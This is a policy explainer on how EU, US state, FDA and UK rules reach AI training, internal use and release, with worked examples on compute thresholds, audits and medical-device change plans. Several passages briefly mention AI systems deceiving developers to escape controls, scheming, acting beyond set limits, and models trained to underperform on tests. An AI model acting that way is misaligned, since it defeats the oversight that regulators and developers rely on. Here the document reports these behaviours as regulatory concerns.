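The stricter one, Article 10, applies only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products. Their developers must record where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, and must check it for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. For example, a developer that trained a recruitment tool on a bank's past hiring decisions would have to consider whether the bank had rarely hired women. The rule takes effect when someone markets the system or puts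 it into service, but in effect it also covers the earlier data collection and design.

Article 10 requires data to be good enough for its purpose. It doesn't address whether a model should learn the material, so an accurate and well-labelled collection of dangerous virus sequences could pass.

Developers also don't have to comply with Article 10 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. It also widened a permission to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, in order to find and correct bias. The permission used to cover only developers of high-risk systems. It now also covers developers of other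 systems and models, under strict conditions, but the new provision doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

The main public rule on data for general-purpose models requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission published a template for it in July 2025. A provider describes its main sources, including public datasets, licensed material, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and names the web domains it scraped the most. It also explains how it dealt with copyright and illegal content. Providers of open-weight models must publish a summary too. The summary can help a newspaper find out whether a company scraped its articles, but it isn't due until the model goes on the market, which is too late to influence what the model learned.

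The AI Office can ask for more detailed documentation of the data, except from providers of open-source models without systemic risk. The summary and documentation requirements don't oblige a provider to exclude any data from training, but the copyright policy does, because the provider must respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining. The general-purpose rules therefore require a developer to exclude a novel if its publisher has opted out, but they don't similarly require it to exclude the genome of a dangerous virus. A company that has signed the code might exclude the genome to reduce systemic risk, or it could train on the genome and add safeguards later.

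Providers that marketed a model before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission doesn't require them to retrain the model where they can't correct past actions, or where recovering information about its training data would be a disproportionate burden, but they have to disclose and justify such gaps.

### Why biological models can fall outside

A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences can be very large and still fall outside all the general-purpose duties. It generates biological sequences, and the Commission's rule of thumb covers only models that generate language, images or video. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include one trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to model weather or physical systems. None of the examples is biological, but a protein model seems more similar to the weather model than to a chatbot.

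A developer couldn't be completely sure of this, because the Act's test is whether a model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the Commission can treat a model as general-purpose even if it doesn't fit the rule of thumb. A DNA model might predict which mutations cause disease, locate genes and design new sequences. A biologist could fairly call these distinct tasks, though a regulator comparing them with what a language model does would probably call them one narrow field.

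Only general-purpose models can count as having systemic risk, so a specialised biological model doesn't become subject to the stricter duties by passing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission would have to conclude that the model is general-purpose before designating it as a systemic risk. The code of practice requires signatories to consider whether their models could help someone carry out a biological attack. It therefore covers a chatbot that gives advice on growing viruses, but probably not a specialised model that designs viral proteins.

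Biden's 2023 order also used 10<sup>23</sup> operations, but as a lower threshold for biological models. The EU uses the same number mainly to identify models that produce language and images. Combining a protein model with a capable language model would make a developer much more likely to come under the EU rules. A biological model could still be part of a high-risk system if someone built it into a medical product.

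### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The digital omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It left the articles on systemic-risk classification, notification and providers' duties unchanged.

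These powers are strongest once a model reaches the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the guidelines anticipate requests for access throughout the lifecycle. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, which might mean changing how it trains a model. It can restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw or recall the model, but it has no express power to halt a training run. A company willing to give up European customers could therefore continue training.

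The omnibus gave the AI Office stronger tools for AI *systems* that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep documents. If a company refuses to cooperate, they can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. In the Dublin example, officials could use these powers to investigate the tool that ranks job applicants, but not simply to inspect a training run.

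The AI Office has begun to use its powers over models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. In September, a Commission spokesman answering a question about incidents with OpenAI's agents said that the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

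Staffing may limit how much of this the AI Office can do before release. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Following several large training runs as they happen would take far more work than checking finished reports, so the office will probably rely heavily on what companies tell it.

The break-in at Hugging Face showed the weakness of relying on companies. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI has signed the code, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. The complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI broke this promise, since a company can publish a blog post within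 the five days. The promise also may not have covered the unreleased model, since that depends on whether the model came from the same pretraining run as one already on the market.

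## State laws on release and internal use in California, New York and Illinois

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to take safety measures before starting a large training run. This went further than the reporting duties in Biden's 2023 executive order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then are less demanding, and mostly require developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report on the results.

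### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds.

The cost test would have made the threshold change with the price of computing. If a chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million and the bill applies, but at $1 it costs $69 million and the bill doesn't, even though the model is the same.

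Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification
- make sure it could shut the model down completely
- write a safety and security protocol, including the tests it would run and the conditions for a shutdown
- publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the state's attorney general

The bill set further duties that applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything except training and evaluating it. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and it could not go ahead if the risk was unreasonable. The company in the earlier example, which cancels a release in July and gives the model to its own staff, would have had to do this assessment before giving staff the model. The bill didn't require a licence to train,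 but the attorney general could have taken a developer to court.

The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* attributes the veto to the bill's "far-reaching provisions". In his veto message, Newsom argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also worried that it could hold back useful innovation.

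The complaint about risky settings is the usual argument for regulating applications instead of models. The complaint about size is a strange reason for having no rule, since the legislature could have added smaller models. But it was a fair criticism of compute thresholds, and it also applies to the law Newsom signed a year later.

### What SB 53 requires

That law, Senate Bill 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026).

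A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Compute that the developer intends to use counts toward this threshold, so the law covers a company from the start of the training run. Most of the demanding duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The DNA model Evo 2 isn't a frontier model, because it isn't general-purpose and its training used about 2% of the threshold.

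The trigger is therefore early. The duties themselves mostly concern later stages.

**The published framework.** A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The parts that bear on decisions before release describe how the company:

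- decides whether a model has capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, and what it does if so
- protects the weights of unreleased models
- reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or makes extensive use of one internally
- manages the risks of internal use, including that a model gets around the company's oversight

These provisions do not restrict what a model may learn. If a large developer listed data exclusion among the safeguards in its framework, the promise would be enforceable, because SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. The developer could still rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because such promises are enforceable, a cautious legal department might well advise making few of them.

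Frontier developers must issue a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. The report doesn't have to describe the training data or the amount of compute, so it reveals less about the earlier stages of development than the EU's mandatory training-data summary.

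A large developer must review its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the report must note whether internal use was involved. The definition is narrow, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer need not report the theft that METR worries about until it causes such harm. The Hugging Face break-in might not have counted either. The clause that comes closest to covering it applies when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to bring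 out that behaviour.

A developer may not retaliate against staff who warn the authorities about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who complained monthly updates on what it has done. These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They may not cover an engineer who notices something alarming in the training data they assemble, although general employment law may still help.

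In the running example, the company begins a training run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in March. SB 53 does not require it to file anything about the run. When the company gives the model to its staff in July, it has to review its assessments if the use is extensive. The Office of Emergency Services may first learn of the model from a summary in October, and the company may never have to tell the public about it.

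### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper, in DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), finds the scope and substance of the three laws very similar, apart from a requirement for audits in Illinois. The main differences are:

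| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large developers register with the state | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year from 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Quarterly | Quarterly | Quarterly, or on another agreed schedule |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
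| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

A large developer must register with New York's Department of Financial Services by filing a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. It therefore has to identify itself before training, although Kwon and Casper point out that the statement doesn't reveal which models it has or what they can do. A company that trains and runs its models elsewhere, and doesn't offer them in New York, doesn't have to file.

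The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar rule, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for developers that fail to file. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. This is the closest the law comes to overseeing funding. The state learns who the big investors are but not what the company promised them, and it can't object.

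The bigger change is that each year a large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, the auditor reports to the developer's board.

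An Illinois auditor can therefore look into how the company handled an unreleased model. But as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, the audit confirms that companies comply "with their own standards". A company whose framework promises one test of virology knowledge a year passes by running that test, whether or not it is enough. The fines are also small. A first violation costs up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large, and later ones cost up to $3 million each.

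Most of these requirements have not taken effect yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists start dates of 1 January 2027 for registration and whistleblower protection, and 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits. The same firm thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers will operate in all of them. That seems right for companies with products to sell. Dougherty (2026) reports in Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

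Congress could still override the state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls one bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so much state law. If a federal standard leaves state law in place, Illinois's agency can let developers follow that standard instead of the state's rules, provided it is at least roughly as strict on incident reports and audits.

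### Three gaps in oversight of internal use

Kwon and Casper examined SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and a federal bill, and found three gaps that could let a model used only inside a company escape oversight.

Unlike most AI laws, California's and New York's explicitly mention internal use, but neither defines "extensive", which could mean how long staff use a model, how many of them use it, how much other software depends on it, or how far the company relies on its output. Suppose twenty researchers use a half-finished model to debug training code in the spring, and by June the whole engineering department depends on it. Nobody decided to "deploy" it at any single moment, so the company can largely choose when the duty began.

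Fixed reporting dates can miss changes to internal models. Developers issue released models in versions because customers want predictable behavior, but internal models have no such customers and can change continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but if the company judged each change immaterial, it would not have had to disclose anything new. The next quarterly summary would describe a system that is still changing. Companies also write the criteria for what counts as a substantial change.

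The states receive summaries but not the test results behind them, so a regulator may not know that there is anything to ask about. Regulators in some other industries see more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps inspectors at nuclear plants.

Anthropic's unreleased models are an example of this gap. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published charts of the company's progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts include three internal models from August, September and November that Anthropic has not released, and the November model scores well above its best public one. California may have received a confidential summary about these models, but the public knows of them only because Anthropic chose to publish the charts.

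#### A federal bill with deeper access

By contrast, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the government much more access. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. The department could demand their code, training data and model weights, and developers could not release a model without complying. The evaluators would look for signs of scheming and loss of control, which can easily arise inside a company.

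The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on release doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company. The duty to hand over materials arguably does, but it applies only on request, and officials can't send a request to a company they don't know is subject to the law. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the law, and nobody would find out unless an employee reported it or the company eventually released the model.

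Under the state laws, by contrast, officials regularly receive summaries without having to ask, but the summaries contain little information. The two approaches would work better together, because officials could use registration and quarterly summaries to decide which companies to ask for the underlying tests.

### The "trust but verify" defence

Defenders of SB 53 don't deny that it is modest. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It relies on the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards, and gives public bodies a way to check what the companies say. The phrase "trust but verify" comes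 from an earlier expert report on frontier AI policy that Newsom commissioned after the veto.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

This is a good argument against writing detailed training rules into a statute. A 2023 law that prescribed particular tests would look dated by now. The argument is also a partial answer to the complaint that companies set their own standards, since nobody yet knows which standards are right, and published frameworks let outsiders compare the ones companies choose.

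SB 53 is weaker on verification. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in it that would let the state check the summaries independently. The law does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who might expose them. These provisions deter lying but do much less about an honest company that ran the wrong tests. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation, better information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI takes over AI research entirely. The "trust" part of "trust but verify" is now in force, but much of the "verify" part is still to be built, and the Illinois audits are its first large piece.

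One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the California office that receives the summaries, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI. These positions are a reason to take the contributors' account of the practical difficulties seriously, and perhaps to discount slightly their confidence in company expertise.

The evidence SB 53 collects also comes mostly from the end of development. Reports at release and summaries of internal use may eventually show that some models are dangerous, but legislators won't learn much from them about which choices of data or training made those models dangerous. They would need that information to write a future rule on those stages.

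### Models below the threshold

All of these duties depend on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a figure that may no longer identify the most capable models. Kaplan (2026) stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many used far less and that people often overestimate the company's training compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes post-training.

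The laws also count computing power used in post-training. The Illinois definition includes the original training run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of pretraining and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> of post-training has used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> in total, just under the threshold. If the developer adds another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> of reinforcement learning a few months later, only the new version becomes a frontier model.

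Better algorithms explain much of the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two- to sixfold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train when Newsom signed SB 53 would have needed about 1 to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> by December 2026. The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would still cover it.

None of this means that Anthropic has dropped out of the state laws. Kaplan said "most", and a reply to the LessWrong post points out that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. One model above the line is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Different duties then behave differently:

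- Duties that attach to the company, such as registration and whistleblower protection, continue as long as it has one frontier model.
- Duties that attach to a model, such as the transparency report, the incident reports and the summaries of internal use, don't apply to its models below the line.

Anthropic could therefore be a registered frontier developer and release a model that advances the state of the art without having to publish a transparency report on it. Illinois "encourages" developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it. Companies that have never trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations have no obligations under these laws, however capable their models become. Training DeepSeek V3 took about a thirtieth of that amount.

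Large companies will probably keep publishing reports on models below the threshold, since they did so before any law required it. But SB 53 was meant to make such voluntary reporting mandatory.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

The easiest fix is to lower the threshold. California could cover most of the models that Kaplan described by adopting 10<sup>25</sup>, but it would have to lower the threshold again before long, and each cut would bring in more developers whose models are far from the frontier. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the trade-off between burdening relatively harmless models with a broad definition and missing dangerous ones with a narrow definition. SB 1047 would have let an agency adjust the threshold, but under SB 53 a state department can only recommend changes, which the legislature has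 to pass.

A capability threshold would track the danger more closely. Kwon and Casper suggest triggers such as sophisticated deception, acting autonomously beyond set limits, or advanced ability in biology or chemistry. But companies could train models to do badly on the tests, and someone has to keep the tests up to date. A capability trigger also comes late in development, as the NSA's hacking benchmark does.

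Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, might fall in between. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has two advantages over compute as a legal trigger. Developers can track it during pretraining, and it still reflects a model's improvement when a better algorithm reduces the compute needed. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ a great deal by the time anyone uses them. A law would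 also need every company to measure loss on the same text.

Lawmakers could instead decide which developers to cover without reference to their models. The revenue test already does this in part, but it suits a law about products better than one about internal use. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell has no revenue, so it is exempt from the duties on large developers, including the summaries of internal use, even if it trains a model far above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such a company is also the most likely to reserve its best model for internal use. A test based on annual spending on AI research and computing would cover it, and would apply before any particular training run began. The drawback is that companies that spend heavily would have to report on harmless models as well, unless the law also sorted models by risk.

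Kwon and Casper offer another option for internal use, in which duties begin when a company relies on a model for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. Regulators would then not need to decide whether a model that helps to build its successor is "research", but they would again have to rely on the company's own account of how it uses the model. A threshold based on the total compute used to run a model would be easier to check, though routine work such as summarising meetings could reach it while work on redesigning the next model might not.

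## Medical devices and image generators

Thresholds for compute, capability or spending are ways to identify dangerous models among general-purpose ones. Single-purpose tools are easier to regulate because lawmakers can write the rule around that purpose. In the United States, a company that wants to sell software for reading medical scans has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how it designed and tested the software. In the United Kingdom, Parliament has passed a law making it an offence to make an AI tool for producing child sexual abuse imagery, although the offence still had no start date in late August 2026. Both rules affect decisions that developers make long before release, and neither depends on how much compute they use.

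### Design controls

A company needs the FDA's authorisation before it sells most AI medical devices, so market entry triggers the review. Most of these devices go through the "510(k)" route, where the company shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. New kinds of device and the riskiest ones go through fuller reviews.

Suppose a company is building software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. It has 60,000 X-rays from four hospitals for training and another 2,000 from three other hospitals for testing. Of the test X-rays, 300 show a collapsed lung.

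The FDA's quality-system rules govern how the company goes about the work. Since 2 February 2026 they have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, which keeps the main steps of the older American "design controls":

| Step | What the X-ray company does |
| --- | --- |
| Planning | Sets out the stages of the work and who is responsible for each |
| Inputs | Writes down requirements, such as finding at least 90% of collapsed lungs in adults |
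| Outputs | Produces the model, the software around it and the instructions for users |
| Review | Holds formal reviews at the planned stages |
| Verification | Tests whether the product meets the written requirements |
| Validation | Checks whether it works for radiologists in realistic conditions |
| Change control | Assesses and records each change before making it |

The written requirements can shape the training data. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray, so a model meant to detect collapsed lungs can score well by learning to spot drains. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), by Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, describes a model that scored 0.94 on patients with drains and 0.77 on patients without them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The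 patients without drains are the ones who need the software, since nobody has treated them yet. If the company writes "works on untreated patients" into its requirements at the start, it knows to collect enough of those X-rays before the final test, when fixing the problem may mean gathering more data and training again.

When the FDA introduced design controls in 1996, it explained that they don't apply to concepts and feasibility studies, and that a company must have a plan once it decides to develop a product. Exploratory training runs can therefore fall outside design controls, much as small experimental runs fall outside the EU's definition of a model's lifecycle. The company keeps records of its work, and an FDA inspector may read them later, often after the device is on sale. The FDA doesn't usually watch the work as it happens.

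### What the company has to describe

The FDA gets its first detailed look at the model in the submission. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, covers the design, development and maintenance of AI devices as well as the contents of the submission, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The agency would like to know how the company collected, cleaned and labelled its data, which patients the data represent, and how the company kept the test data separate from the training data. Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require similar attention to data quality.

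The separation matters because hospitals differ in their machines, patients and habits. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), by John Zech and colleagues, describes a model trained on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its score fell from 0.93 on new X-rays from those systems to 0.82 at a third. Zech and colleagues also found that a model could identify an X-ray's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a model can use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis, but that clue doesn't work at other hospitals.

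Reviewers also need to know what is in the test set. Suppose the X-ray model finds 276 of the 300 collapsed lungs, or 92%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly:

$$0.92 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{300}} \approx 0.92 \pm 0.03$$

The true figure is probably between 89% and 95%, which may be good enough. But if only 40 of the 300 X-rays came from portable bedside machines, the margin of error for those machines would be about plus or minus 8 percentage points. The company could show little about bedside use, even though the overall result looks precise.

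If the reviewers aren't satisfied, they can ask for more evidence or refuse to authorise the device. They can't order the company to retrain the model, but retraining may be the company's best option if it wants to sell the device.

Not all of these documents carry the same weight. The quality rules are binding, while guidance only describes the FDA's current thinking, and a draft doesn't yet do even that:

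| Document | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Quality-system rules, including design controls | Binding, with the current version in force since February 2026 |
| Guidance on change plans | Final, reissued in August 2025 |
| Guidance on the lifecycle of AI devices and what to submit | Draft from January 2025 |

The final version of the draft is on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda, which covers documents the agency intends to publish if it has the resources.

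### Approving later training in advance

The X-ray company wants to retrain its model each year on data from the hospitals that buy it. A significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new submission, which would make frequent retraining slow and expensive. The company can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, and the FDA authorises them along with the device. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) expects these plans to be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

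FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance. A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. For the X-ray reader, the plan might look like this:

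- **Modifications.** Once a year, the company may retrain the model on adult chest X-rays from up to ten new hospitals. The software will still look only for collapsed lungs.
- **Method.** Two radiologists label each new X-ray, and a third settles disagreements. The company tests the new model on X-rays from hospitals that contributed nothing to training. It releases the new version only if it finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs, raises no more false alarms than the old version, and does no worse on any of the main types of X-ray machine.
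- **Impact assessment.** The company explains what could go wrong, such as the model getting better at the new hospitals and worse at the old ones, and how the tests would catch it.

The FDA may negotiate over these details. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the agency expects some plans to need revision before it can authorise them. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the final guidance stuck closely to the draft, except that it covers AI in general instead of only machine learning.

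A year later, the company collects 15,000 X-rays from six new hospitals and retrains the model. What it does next depends on what it changed and how the tests went:

| What happens | What the company has to do |
| --- | --- |
| The new model passes every test in the plan | Record the results in its quality system, update the labelling and release the new version |
| The new model finds more collapsed lungs but raises more false alarms | Keep the old version or train again |
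| The company let one radiologist label the X-rays to save money | Repeat the work according to the plan, or make a new submission |
| The company also taught the model to find pneumonia | Make a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover a second disease |

The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A company with a plan for such changes could train twenty versions of a model, test them all on the same X-rays and release the one that scored best by chance. A good plan therefore limits how often the company may reuse its test data.

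Change plans are unusual among AI rules because the FDA approves a training method before the training happens. It sees how the company trained the first version only after that training is done, but for later versions it agrees in advance to the data sources, the labelling and the pass mark. The company can still retrain however it likes in its own laboratory, as long as it doesn't sell the result.

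### How much the public learns

The FDA publishes a summary of each device it clears, and these summaries often leave out the training data. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the summaries for 691 devices. About 53% didn't give the size of the training sample, 47% didn't describe the study design, and 95.5% lacked demographic information. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 summaries on 17 items and found an average score of 3.3. Summaries published after the FDA issued good-practice principles in 2021 scored only about 0.9 points higher.

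Both studies measure what companies told the public. FDA reviewers see the full submission, so a summary with little detail doesn't prove that they failed to ask about the data. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the X-ray reader can't ask the reviewers, so if the summary doesn't describe the patients whose data was used for training, the hospital can't tell whether they resemble its own patients. The draft guidance includes an example of a "model card", a short standard description of a model, which would help if companies adopted it.

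### The UK offence

British law takes a much blunter approach to AI tools for producing child sexual abuse imagery. The images were already illegal, including AI-generated ones, but the models that offenders had adapted to make them were not. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take off-the-shelf models and train them further on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and some sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, found a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

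Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and directors who consent to their company's offence are liable too. Someone who receives such a tool without asking for it has a defence if they don't keep it for an unreasonable time. So does someone who possesses or supplies one without knowing or having cause to suspect what it is.

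The offence doesn't depend on release. Someone who adapts an image model on their own computer and never shares it commits the offence when they adapt it, and continues to commit it while they keep the model. The law therefore doesn't have the internal-use gap found in the American state laws. It also covers post-training directly, because offenders usually get what they want by adapting an existing model.

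However, the offence does not give the authorities routine access to information about how models are trained. Police first have to find the model, probably on a seized device or through a sale, and then show that somebody made or adapted it for this use. Training on thousands of abuse images would be strong evidence of that, and so would an advertisement.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the government is bringing it into force in stages. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* itself, the offence starts only on a date ministers choose, and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland choose their own dates. Police have more guidance on a parallel set of offences for tools that make fake intimate images of people, often called "nudification" apps. The Home Office published that guidance, *Making or supplying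 purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October.

### Letting testers break the law safely

The strict law on abuse images also hindered safety testing. A developer could find out whether its image generator could produce them only by trying, and it committed a crime if the safeguards failed. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explained that companies were "legally blocked" from running such tests or faced "significant legal risk" if they did, so they couldn't find out when safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

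Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a defence for testers it authorises. They may investigate whether someone made a tool for producing illegal images, or test whether an ordinary tool can produce them. The defence can cover both the tool and the images it produces, and it extends to extreme pornography and fake intimate images. The government can attach conditions, charge fees, withdraw an authorisation and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by at most a fine.

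This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect anyone until the government makes regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and then authorises particular testers.

Testers could in principle check a half-trained model, because the section doesn't mention release. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister Lord Hanson presented testing as a way for companies to find weaknesses and design out harmful outputs. Such changes are easiest to make during development, when the company can still change the training data or the post-training. When the government announced the measure in November 2025, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would "ensure AI systems can be made safe at the source", quoted in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

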